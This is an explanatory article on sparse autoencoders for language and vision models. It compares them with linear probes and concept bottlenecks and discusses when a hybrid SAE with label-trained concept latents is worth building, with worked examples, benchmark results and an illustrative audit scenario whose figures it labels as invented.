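# Adding named concepts to sparse autoencoders without losing feature discovery

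## What sparse autoencoders, probes and concept bottlenecks each provide

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long list learned from data. Researchers train SAEs to find out what a model represents, without deciding beforehand what any of the directions should mean. With supervised methods, researchers first name a concept, then gather examples with and without it and fit a detector. A hybrid SAE attempts both by using labels to train some of its units on named concepts and leaving the rest free to describe whatever else the data contain.

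Adding named concepts to a sparse autoencoder would give researchers fixed units for concepts they already care about, such as a social bias or deceptive behaviour, while leaving other units free to learn features nobody thought to name. But both sets of units contribute to the same reconstruction, so the labels might interfere with feature discovery, and the free units might still encode parts of the named concepts. The main questions about these designs are whether either problem occurs and how to detect it.

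### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called the activation h, for every token at each layer. The length of h is the layer's width, which is 512 in Pythia-70M, one of the small models used in early SAE work. Image models produce comparable vectors. Each coordinate of h is often called a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input, so reading each neuron as a single concept usually doesn't work.

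The usual working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions instead:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Each w is a fixed vector in activation space, and each f is the strength of one property, such as French text or a mention of a dog, in the current input. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. It allows more properties than dimensions, because a space of m dimensions has only m mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Superposition means storing more properties than there are dimensions.

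*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks that had to represent five synthetic properties in two dimensions. When the properties were dense, training kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity the networks represented four properties as two opposed pairs, and at 90% they represented all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes interference, because a readout along one direction picks up some of every overlapping one. Sparse properties are seldom active together, so interference is less of a problem as they become rarer. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

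*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses a stricter definition of superposition with two conditions. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still recover each property's value to within a stated tolerance. Polysemantic neurons alone don't meet this definition, because rotating two perpendicular directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both properties even though the directions still don't overlap. The survey also reports cases that fit the linear picture badly. For example, some models seem to place days of the week and months on circles in a plane, which one direction with one strength cannot describe. This circular interpretation is contested.

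### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE estimates the directions from activations alone. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(U h + b_e)

ĥ = D z + b

The encoder turns the m numbers of h into a code z with M coordinates, where M is usually much larger than m. Each coordinate is a latent. The function σ is a nonlinearity, in the simplest case the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's own column of D, its decoder vector, and adds the results to a constant b. What remains, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. Training minimises

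‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_M|)

The second term, the L1 penalty, discourages the autoencoder from using many latents at once. Without it, a code wider than the activation could reconstruct h in infinitely many ways, and the latents would have no particular meaning.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied this method to language models, as Bricken and colleagues did the same year. Cunningham's group also used the decoder vectors as the rows of the encoder. They fixed the length of each decoder vector at one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without worsening the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the vectors.

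Most parts of the training method have changed since then. The L1 penalty limits how many latents are active, but it also biases their values downward because it grows with their size. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of the code for each input, which sets the number of active latents directly. BatchTopK sets that number on average over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the code to each reconstruct the activation on their own. SAEs have also grown larger, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

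Suppose activations have two dimensions and the SAE has three latents, with zero biases and decoder vectors d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder reuses the decoder vectors as its rows, as in the 2023 version. The activation (1.4, 0.8), which is 2d₁ + d₂, gives the inner products 1.4, −0.2 and −1.48. The ReLU turns these into the code (1.4, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1.4, 0). The code misses the second property because interference from the first makes its inner product negative. If the first two encoder rows are changed to (1, 0.75) and (0, 1.25) and the decoder stays the same, the code becomes (2, 1, 0) and the reconstruction is exact.

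| Activation | Encoder | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ = (2, 0) | reused vectors | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.4, 0.8) | reused vectors | (1.4, 0, 0) | (1.4, 0) | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.4, 0.8) | changed rows | (2, 1, 0) | (1.4, 0.8) | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2d₁ + d₃ = (1.4, −0.8) | reused vectors | (1.4, 0, 0) | (1.4, 0) | 0.64 | 0.78 |
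| 2d₁ + d₃ = (1.4, −0.8) | changed rows | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 1.00 | 1.08 |

The changed encoder does better on one pair of properties and worse on another, so the best encoder depends on which combinations occur in the data. A top-k rule with k = 1 would keep the 2 in the code (2, 1, 0), discard the 1, and return (2, 0), with a squared error of 1.

Training an SAE needs no labels, but it provides only a sparse code with low reconstruction error on data like the training data. A person or a language model still has to work out what each latent means, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that this moves the annotation work from before training to after it, and that the work starts over with every new model, layer or SAE. Good scores also provide little reassurance about the directions.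 Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

The strength of an SAE is that it produces concepts without being given them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue for SAEs on this basis in *Position*. They say that SAEs do poorly against simple baselines when the concept is an input to the task, but do well when the task is to find concepts that nobody could have specified.

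### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts from an activation h whether a named property is present. It usually computes v·h + c and converts the result into a probability, with v and c fitted by logistic regression. Training a probe requires activations from both positive and negative examples, labelled for the property. The same labelled texts can be used to train probes on any layer of any model.

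A linear probe's high accuracy on held-out examples shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues note that even randomly initialised networks make many functions of the input linearly readable. They also describe experiments by Gurnee and colleagues on single neurons that detect French text. Although French could be detected in both models tested, switching off one such neuron raised the loss on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

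Poor performance by a linear probe also doesn't prove that the property is missing from the representation. If a single dimension stores two rare properties as h = f₁ − f₂, a decoder with a ReLU can use the sign to separate them, and it recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer. The best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance of either.

The direction a probe uses to read a property can also differ from the direction along which the property enters the activation. In the numerical case above, a probe with v = (0, 1.25) returns 0 for 2d₁ and 1 for 2d₁ + d₂, but the property enters the activation along (−0.6, 0.8). The difference matters for steering, which means changing a latent's value, or adding its decoder vector, to change the model's output. Steering along the probe's direction moves the activation somewhat off the line along which the property normally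 moves it.

The main limit of probes is that each covers only the property its labels describe, and as Davies and Khakzar argue, nobody can know in advance which properties a model relies on. Adding more probes doesn't solve this. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, built a dictionary from labels for a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right person's name. They used each attribute's average shift in the activation as its direction. Replacing the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction preserved the model's behaviour, and editing two entries was enough to control the answer. SAEs trained on the same narrow data came close to matching the dictionary, but SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, perhaps partly because they received less tuning. However, building the labelled dictionary was possible only because earlier work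 had identified the attributes that mattered.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model builds named concepts into the network. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for image classification in 2020. The network first computes one number per concept, ĉ = g(x), then computes its answer from those numbers alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the answer, so it needs concept labels as well as task labels. Domain experts chose the original concept lists, and some newer versions use a language model to propose them, but in both cases the list is chosen before training.

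Unlike a probe, a concept bottleneck routes every concept that influences the answer through a known unit, because f receives only ĉ. A user who corrects a unit therefore changes the input on which the answer depends. The same restriction means that if the answer depends on something outside the list of concepts, the model either loses accuracy or passes the extra information through the values of the named units. For example, a "has wings" unit that has a value of 0.83 for one bird and 0.91 for another may be carrying information about more than wings. Like a probe, a bottleneck discovers no new concepts, because it learns only the ones it is given.

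It also requires changing the base model. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as too heavy to scale easily to large models, and presents its own hybrid SAE as a bottleneck attached afterwards to a frozen model.

### One latent per concept, one concept per latent

Disentanglement here means that each named concept has one latent and each of those latents carries one concept. Older work on disentangled representations usually assumed statistically independent factors. Yang and colleagues observe that language often violates this assumption. For example, a person's employer and the city where they work are correlated. The one-to-one definition doesn't require independence, but correlated concepts make it harder to meet.

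A match between a latent and a concept needs to be checked in both directions. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of data points and shows that finding a latent for a concept and finding a concept for a latent may not agree. For example, a latent that fires on both dogs and wolves might be the best dog detector in the SAE, even though its best description is "canine". Picking the top latent for each concept is a common way to search an SAE, but it doesn't show what else that latent responds to.

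Feature splitting is one of two well-documented ways in which unsupervised SAEs fail to match latents to concepts one-to-one. A wider SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones, so that "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase L and another for those that begin with a capital L. Sometimes the narrower latents reflect real structure, but Makelov and colleagues showed that the SAE loss can be lower with a thousand latents than with two, even on synthetic data built from only two features.

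Feature absorption happens when one property always accompanies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" can include the "starts with S" direction in its decoder vector while the general "starts with S" latent does not activate. This gives the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of two. In an SAE for the model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found an apparently clean "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81, that did not activate on "short". They found absorption in every SAE they tested.

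### The hybrid code

A hybrid SAE divides the code into concept latents, which learn from labels, and free latents, which don't:

z = [z_concept; z_free]

ĥ = D_c z_concept + D_f z_free + b

Its loss adds a term for the labels to the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity. Yang and colleagues assigned 6 latents to named relations, such as a person's birth city, and left 10,000 free. For a harder task, they assigned 20 and left 100,000 free. *Concept-SAE* (2025) also adds a concept reconstruction to a free one, but uses learned modules instead of the two matrices. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained SAE, which often lacks concepts that users want. It prunes the less useful latents and adds a concept module.

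All of these differ from a true bottleneck because they include the free term, D_f z_free. If ĥ replaces h inside the model, later layers receive this term too, so information about a named concept can bypass that concept's own latent.

**How labels can harm the free latents.** Rearranging the formula gives the free latents their target:

D_f z_free ≈ h − b − D_c z_concept

The free latents have to complete or undo whatever the concept latents put into the reconstruction. Suppose a named concept has direction w₁, and an unnamed property with direction w₂ appears in 90% of the inputs that contain the concept and in 10% of the others. If we set the concept latent to its label, 0 or 1, and fit its decoder vector by least squares before training the free latents, we get w₁ + 0.8w₂, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and a bias of b = 0.1w₂. Steering with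 this decoder vector would add much of the unnamed property along with the concept.

The remainder is 0.9w₂ when the property occurs without the concept, 0.1w₂ when they occur together, and −0.9w₂ when the concept occurs alone. Because latents cannot be negative, the free half needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, one for "the property without the concept" and one for "the concept without the property". Neither represents the property itself, whereas an unsupervised SAE could have given w₂ a single latent. Training the two halves together lets the concept's decoder vector move back towards w₁, so the size of the distortion depends on the training method.

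Concept latents can also crowd out free ones. If a top-k rule with k = 32 covers the whole code, five active concept latents leave 27 places for free latents. Reserved latents also use up width. Reserving six latents out of ten thousand hardly matters, but reserving several hundred in a small SAE might. Dictionaries with too few latents tend to merge correlated properties into one latent, an error Shi and colleagues call hedging.

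**How free latents can keep part of a concept.** The reconstruction term constrains only the sum of the two halves. Go back to "starts with S" and "short", and give them perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length one, so that the activation on "short" is h = w₁ + w₂. Let the concept latent for "starts with S" have decoder vector w₁ and take the value 1 − δ there. Let a free latent take the value 1 with decoder vector w₂ + δw₁. Then

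(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

for every δ between 0 and 1. The reconstruction error is zero throughout, but the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 2 − δ times λ, so training favours a larger δ. Shi and colleagues use this family of solutions to explain absorption in ordinary SAEs, where it ends at δ = 1 with the general latent silent. Scaling the free decoder vector to length one weakens the effect without removing it: at δ = 0.5 the two latents sum to 1.62 instead of 1.5, still below 2.

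A label that records only "present" keeps the concept latent's activation from falling below the detection threshold, but it doesn't prevent smaller drops. At δ = 0.5, the concept latent fires correctly on "short" and would pass a detection test, yet setting it to zero removes only half of the concept from the reconstruction because the other half is in a free latent. This is one form of leakage, which includes both information about a named concept that remains in the free latents and unrelated information that enters a concept latent.

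The incentive depends on which latents the penalty covers. Yang and colleagues apply L1 to the whole code, which keeps the incentive. The free module's loss in *Concept-SAE* penalises only the free latents. In the example above, with decoder vectors of length one, this would reverse the incentive because the free latent has to grow from 1 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

To counter leakage, Yang and colleagues add a penalty on any correlation between concept latents and free latents. But this penalty can also remove legitimate discoveries from the free latents. For example, a free latent that tracks only employers will correlate with a concept latent for the city where someone works, so the penalty applies to it just as it would to a leak.

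## Deciding whether a hybrid is needed

The simplest alternative to a hybrid is for a team to train or download an ordinary SAE for exploration and fit a separate linear probe for each concept it can name. The labels can't distort the SAE's latents because they aren't used to train it, and the team can add or correct a probe without retraining anything else. A hybrid is worth the extra work only if it offers something that the SAE and probes don't.

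A hybrid could offer a shared reconstruction, in which named and unnamed concepts contribute to the same sum and a user can see how much of an activation each one accounts for. A probe's score isn't part of such a sum, so if a probe detects French in a text and three SAE latents fire on the same text, the user cannot tell how far the probe and the latents describe the same part of the activation.

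A hybrid could also keep known concepts out of the free latents. An ordinary SAE learns many of these concepts too, often split across several latents, and anyone exploring it has to read past them. An easier alternative is to correlate every latent with the labels and set aside the ones that match. This works for latents that only duplicate a known concept, but setting aside a latent like the one for "short", which had absorbed part of "starts with S", would discard "short" as well.

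The last potential benefit is editing. A concept latent has a decoder vector, so a user can change the latent's value and pass the result back to the model. A probe provides only a direction for detecting the concept, which can work poorly for editing. But labels can also provide a steering vector without an SAE, most simply by subtracting the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. The relevant baseline for editing is therefore a supervised steering vector.

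A team can also use labels to search a trained SAE for a latent that already matches the concept. This takes less work than training a hybrid, but the SAE has to contain such a latent.

### How many named concepts an ordinary SAE contains

Kulkarni and colleagues counted them for an SAE with 65,536 latents. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using activations from the image encoder of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. They then checked five lists of concept names against it.

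| Concept list | Concepts found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broden (objects and simple visual attributes) | 1,153 of 1,197 | 96% |
| VLG-CBM (related to ImageNet) | 3,445 of 4,729 | 73% |
| DECIDER (related to ImageNet) | 4,333 of 7,827 | 55% |
| 3,000 common English words | 1,857 of 3,000 | 62% |
| 20,000 common English words | 5,596 of 20,000 | 28% |

The count relies on CLIP-Dissect, a tool that records each latent's activations over a set of images and uses CLIP to score how well every concept name fits every image. It then gives each latent the one name whose scores best match that latent's activations. A concept counts as found if at least one latent received its name.

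This measure can count too many concepts or too few. The tool always assigns the best name available, and the method as described has no minimum score, so a latent that responds to nothing recognisable can still add a concept to the total. Near-synonyms can make the count too low. If every relevant latent fits "sofa" slightly better than "couch", then "couch" counts as missing even though the SAE detects couches. Long lists contain more synonyms, and lists of common words also include words like "although" that no photograph shows. The 28% figure is therefore weak evidence of a gap. The two ImageNet-related lists provide stronger evidence, since the SAE trained on those images, but synonyms could account for some of their missing concepts too. The count also leaves out any concept that several latents represent only jointly.

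Even a concept that really is missing from the SAE may still be present in CLIP's activations, where a probe could find it. The count is a good reason not to rely on an ordinary SAE for a fixed list of concepts, but it is as much a reason to add probes as to add concept latents. Kulkarni and colleagues train concept latents only for the names that their pruned SAE lacks.

### Reading known concepts from an SAE

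If an SAE separates concepts well, its latents should make good inputs for a classifier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. As baselines, they trained five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on the final token's activation in the language model Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE version, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on them.

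To avoid picking a winner from the test results, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without them, and compared the test scores. With up to 1,024 training examples, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also gave no average advantage when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half of the labels, although they had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor.

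SAE probes also often generalised worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after translation into French. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

An apparent advantage for SAEs also shrank when the baselines improved. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when the baselines also used the whole text.

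One result does favour unsupervised latents. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled for grammaticality, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the 1,000 labels checked. On the disputed sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression trained on the original labels. A likely reason is that the regression had learned some of the labelling errors. Logistic regression could also expose the bad labels, once someone read the sentences where its predictions differed from the labels. A hybrid's concept latents would also be trained on labels, so they could learn labelling errors too.

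These results don't show that a hybrid would detect concepts badly. An SAE probe uses a code from an encoder trained only to reconstruct, whereas a concept latent has its own encoder row, which is applied directly to h and trained on the labels. With a linear encoder, the concept latent is essentially a linear probe with a decoder vector attached, so it could match an ordinary probe, but there is little reason to expect it to detect concepts better.

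### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts. The concepts came from published descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some of the test examples used a related word in a different sense to catch crude detectors.

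For steering, each method altered Gemma while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall. The table gives averages over four layers, two in each of two models.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
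|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words (word counts only) | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (finetuning with small added matrices) | – | 0.615 |

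In detection, most of the SAE's deficit came from choosing the wrong latent. Using the training labels to choose one raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so spotting vocabulary is enough to score well on this test, and small differences at the top of the table may not carry over to more abstract concepts.

The methods ranked very differently on steering. The linear probe was among the best at detection but among the worst at steering, so adding a probe beside an SAE isn't enough for editing. Subtracting average activations steered better with the same labels, and ReFT-r1 steered much better. ReFT-r1 trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to produce responses that contain it. The basic hybrid loss has no term for the model's responses, so a concept latent could reconstruct and detect well but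 still steer worse than ReFT-r1.

Prompting beat every method that edits activations. A team that only wants a model to mention or avoid a concept should try a prompt first. Editing activations is more useful for testing whether the model relies on a concept already in its input, which a prompt cannot isolate.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes a labelled dictionary made for this purpose for GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The labels recorded the repeated name, the other name and the order in which they appeared. An SAE might divide the task into different concepts, so the test of control did not depend on what its latents meant. For each sentence, an algorithm could choose any latents to remove and any to add.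 The score compared the result with that of swapping in the activation from a sentence with the desired names or order. The SAEs' weaker control therefore cannot be due to misinterpreting their latents.

Makelov and colleagues also found that when two attributes both mattered to the task, an SAE tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. They call this feature occlusion. It is stronger evidence for supervision than the coverage count, because the missed attribute affected the model's answer and labels recovered it. But the labelled dictionary had no free latents, so while the result supports using labels, it doesn't show that a hybrid is better.

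### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues use their distinction between known and unknown concepts to explain the negative results on detection and steering. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a known concept than the original activation, so a classifier trained on the activation has an advantage. Prompting has an advantage in steering because developers train language models to follow instructions.

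Peng and colleagues think SAEs suit questions such as which concepts predict whether readers will click on a headline. The answer might be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that is "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher couldn't have picked it out beforehand. They also point to work that uses SAE-like methods to find which concepts a language model represents while it does addition or writes a poem. They don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, and they see a growing number of positive results there.

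Taken alone, this argument favours separate tools over a hybrid. If supervised methods are better for known concepts and SAEs are better for unknown ones, a team can use both. A hybrid makes more sense when the two jobs interfere with each other. For example, researchers may already know that headlines phrased as questions attract clicks, and want to know what else does. Latents that correlate with questions will also predict clicks and clutter the results. Even then, a simpler remedy is to include the question label in the regression and look for latents that improve the prediction further. This helps rank the latents but doesn't repair one that mixes questions with something else.

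### Selecting better latents for steering

The poor steering results for SAEs may partly reflect how researchers chose the latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model produce it. To find the latter, they list the 20 vocabulary tokens that a latent's decoder vector favours most, then raise the latent sharply while the model continues the neutral prompt "In my experience,". The output score is the resulting increase in

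(1 − r/V) p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. This takes one pass through the model and no labels.

High input and output scores rarely occurred in the same latent. One latent in an early layer fired reliably on the word "primary", but raising it far enough to have an effect made the model repeat "school". A latent in a later layer had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and produced fluent sentences about hair. A hybrid that trains its concept latents only to detect concepts could therefore end up with latents that don't steer the output toward those concepts, especially in early layers, where detection and influence on the output differed most.

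On AxBench, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score in Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 at those layers. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing against the original benchmark's SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Against their own unfiltered scores, the gains are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. The filter also removes concepts for which the SAE has no good steering latent, so the filtered averages cover only the remaining concepts, while the LoRA averages cover all of them. A team with a fixed list of concepts would need another method for the ones removed.

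The 2026 results are better for SAEs but have a similar limitation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used Stack Exchange post tags, such as "baseball", as labels. They measured how often each latent fired in each post, and matched tags to latents with an F1 score adjusted for how common the tag was. After removing latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches. Latents matched to tags from several forums steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but less well than prompting.

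Removing the output score from this procedure made only a modest difference, so good detection was nearly enough for steering. In AxBench, by contrast, choosing latents with labels did not improve steering. The difference may be partly because Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the strongest matches and used simpler concepts, which also raised the scores for prompting. Their method didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well. An ordinary SAE can therefore be enough for some simple topics in some models, but a team still has to check its own list of concepts.

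Searching for a single best latent may be a mistake. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents only by their statistical scores was suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. Latents close to a probe's direction steered about as well as the top-scoring ones, which suggests that feature splitting had spread the concept across them. Adding these nearby latents to the selection is another option to try before training a hybrid.

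### A decision procedure

None of these experiments compares a hybrid with an SAE plus separate supervised tools, but they do suggest trying the simpler separate tools first and seeing what they fail to do. Suppose a team auditing a language model that rates job applications has a list of four concepts and also wants to discover what else affects the ratings. The numbers below are invented.

| Concept | Purpose | Probe AUC | Best SAE latent, AUC | Choice |
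|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in French | Flag it | 0.99 | 0.98 | Probe |
| Career break | Test its effect on ratings | 0.95 | 0.94 | Existing SAE latent |
| Applicant's gender | Test its effect and find what else matters | 0.96 | 0.81 | Possible concept latent |
| Exaggerated experience | Flag it | 0.56 | 0.55 | Better labels or another layer |

A hybrid is worth considering only if the team has specific concepts in mind and also wants to discover features it hasn't named. This team has four named concepts and wants to find other features, so it continues. Probes and steering vectors would be enough if it cared only about those four, and without a list it could use an ordinary SAE.

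The team fits a probe for each concept and tests it on applications held out from training, including some that differ from the training examples in style or language. The probe for exaggerated experience does barely better than guessing. A concept latent with a linear encoder would use the same activation and probably do no better, so a hybrid wouldn't help. The team needs better labels, a different layer or a nonlinear detector.

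**Concepts that only need to be detected don't require a hybrid.** The team wants to know which applications are in French but has no reason to edit that property, so the probe is enough.

**The team tries to edit the remaining concepts with existing tools.** For career breaks and gender, it compares the best SAE latents with a steering vector made from average activations. A good edit changes the intended concept and leaves the others alone. The team can check this with its probes and by reading the model's output. An existing latent works well for career breaks. For gender, the best latent responds only to pronouns, and the steering vector also changes the applicant's apparent occupation, because most of the nurses in the sample are women. The team balances the examples by occupation and recomputes the vector. If that fixes the problem, the team no longer needs a hybrid for editing.

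**The team checks whether known concepts are mixed into the discoveries.** It ranks the SAE's latents by how much they improve a prediction of the ratings that already includes the labels for French, career breaks and gender, then reads the top 40. Suppose nine of them respond to combinations such as "a woman applying for a nursing job". The team cannot discard these latents without losing information about occupation, but it cannot treat them as latents for occupation alone. It could handle one or two such latents by hand, but nine are enough to make a hybrid worth trying.

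**The team should reserve as few latents as possible and train a control.** Only gender needs a concept latent here. The control is an unsupervised SAE with the same data, width and sparsity as the hybrid. Labels can create mixed latents as well as remove them, so the team counts the mixed latents in both SAEs. It also checks whether the hybrid has lost any useful latents that the control found. If the hybrid has just as many mixed latents as the control, or has lost discoveries that matter to the audit, the team should keep the ordinary SAE, the probes and the steering vector.

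## Choosing the concepts and producing labels

A team training a hybrid has to choose which concepts get their own latents, then determine which training examples contain each concept. How the team defines each concept matters as much as which concepts it chooses. In the job-application audit, gender labels based on stated pronouns would train a different latent from labels guessed from first names.

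### Supervising only the missing concepts

Published hybrids get their concept lists in different ways. Yang and colleagues use the relations in a small database of facts. *Concept-SAE* has the language model GPT-4o propose visual attributes that several image categories share, such as fur. Kulkarni and colleagues let the user supply any list of names, and then shorten it:

C = C_user \ C_retained

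C_user is the user's list, and C_retained contains the names that CLIP-Dissect gave to latents that survive pruning. The backslash denotes set difference, so only names in C_user that are not in C_retained get concept latents.

The full SAE had no latents for 1,284 of the names on the VLG-CBM list, which the main experiment uses. The finished hybrid has 32,169 latents, with 30,000 from the SAE and about 2,170 for supervised concepts. Roughly 900 of those concepts were therefore missing only because pruning had removed their latents. A team could avoid some of these losses by not pruning latents that match its concept list.

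The rule saves labels and avoids duplicates, but it leaves the concept latents with the concepts the SAE failed to learn. Kulkarni and colleagues say these concepts are relatively difficult, which makes it harder for concept latents to outperform the retained ones. In one steering test, concept latents averaged 0.231 and retained latents 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kulkarni and colleagues' other results only weakly support this explanation. When they removed the SAE and gave every name on the list its own latent, including the easier ones, the steering score rose only to 0.238. That version had no free latents to help with reconstruction, which may have held its score down. The retained latents also had an advantage unrelated to difficulty, because they had been kept partly for their high steering scores.

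Some of the supervised concepts, such as "face", "trees" and "building", don't look difficult, and an SAE trained on ImageNet very likely represents them. If they count as missing only because the relevant latents got more specific names, the rule creates duplicates. Wrongly counting a concept as found is more serious, because the rule then drops it and no latent learns it from labels. For a short list, a team can test each matching latent on a few dozen labelled examples before dropping the concept.

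### Yes/no answers with masks

*Concept-SAE* uses two existing models to label each image for each concept:

1. A vision-language model, which answers text questions about images, decides whether the concept is present. The answer becomes a score of 1 or 0.
2. A segmentation model, which marks the part of an image that matches a description, produces a mask for the concept.
3. If the answer in step 1 was no, the pipeline sets the whole mask to zero. Otherwise it keeps the mask.

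The concept module then learns to predict both the score and the mask from the activation. Step 3 removes masks that the segmentation model drew for absent concepts, but a wrong "no" also deletes a correct mask. If the vision-language model regularly misses short beards, the trained latent will tend to miss them too. If the masks for "beard" cover the whole lower face, the score can still be accurate while the concept's part of the reconstruction includes the mouth and chin.

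This method needs an answer and a mask for every combination of image and concept, so labelling 100,000 images for 100 concepts takes 10 million of each. The method suits objects and body parts with a clear outline. The instructions to GPT-4o exclude "color" and "texture" as too broad to segment, and *Concept-SAE* lists abstract and widely distributed concepts as a limitation.

### CLIP scores as labels

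Kulkarni and colleagues use a small CLIP model, ViT-B/16, to score how similar each image is to each concept name. The score serves as a pseudo-label, a machine-made substitute for a human label. For each concept k, training minimises

−cos(c_k³, y_k³)

Here c_k contains the concept latent's values for a batch of images, before any top-k rule is applied, and y_k contains CLIP's scores for the same images. Both are normalised, and the cube applies to each entry separately. Cubing makes the highest scores dominate, because an entry of 3 becomes 27 while an entry of 1 stays at 1.

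CLIP needs to process each image and each name only once. Asking a separate yes/no question for every pairing of ImageNet's about 1.28 million training images with the 2,170 concepts would require about 2.8 billion answers. CLIP scores also work for concepts without an outline, such as "mess" and "super hero", which are both concept latents in the experiment.

CLIP's scores rank images by how well they fit a name but don't set a threshold for when the concept is present, so a team that wants a yes/no detector still has to choose one using checked examples. The latent can also pick up CLIP's associations. If CLIP gives high "leash" scores to dogs without leashes, the latent will learn to fire on those dogs. Because the loss depends mostly on the highest scores, a team should inspect the top-scoring images for each concept first.

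### Labels from question templates

Yang and colleagues generated text whose labels they already knew. They invented 1,000 people, gave each of them six facts, such as an employer and a birth city, and wrote four question templates for each type of fact. They labeled each question with the type of fact its template was written for, so a question made from "Where was [name] born?" got the label "birth city". They then ran each question through GPT-2 and trained the SAE on the activation at the question's last token.

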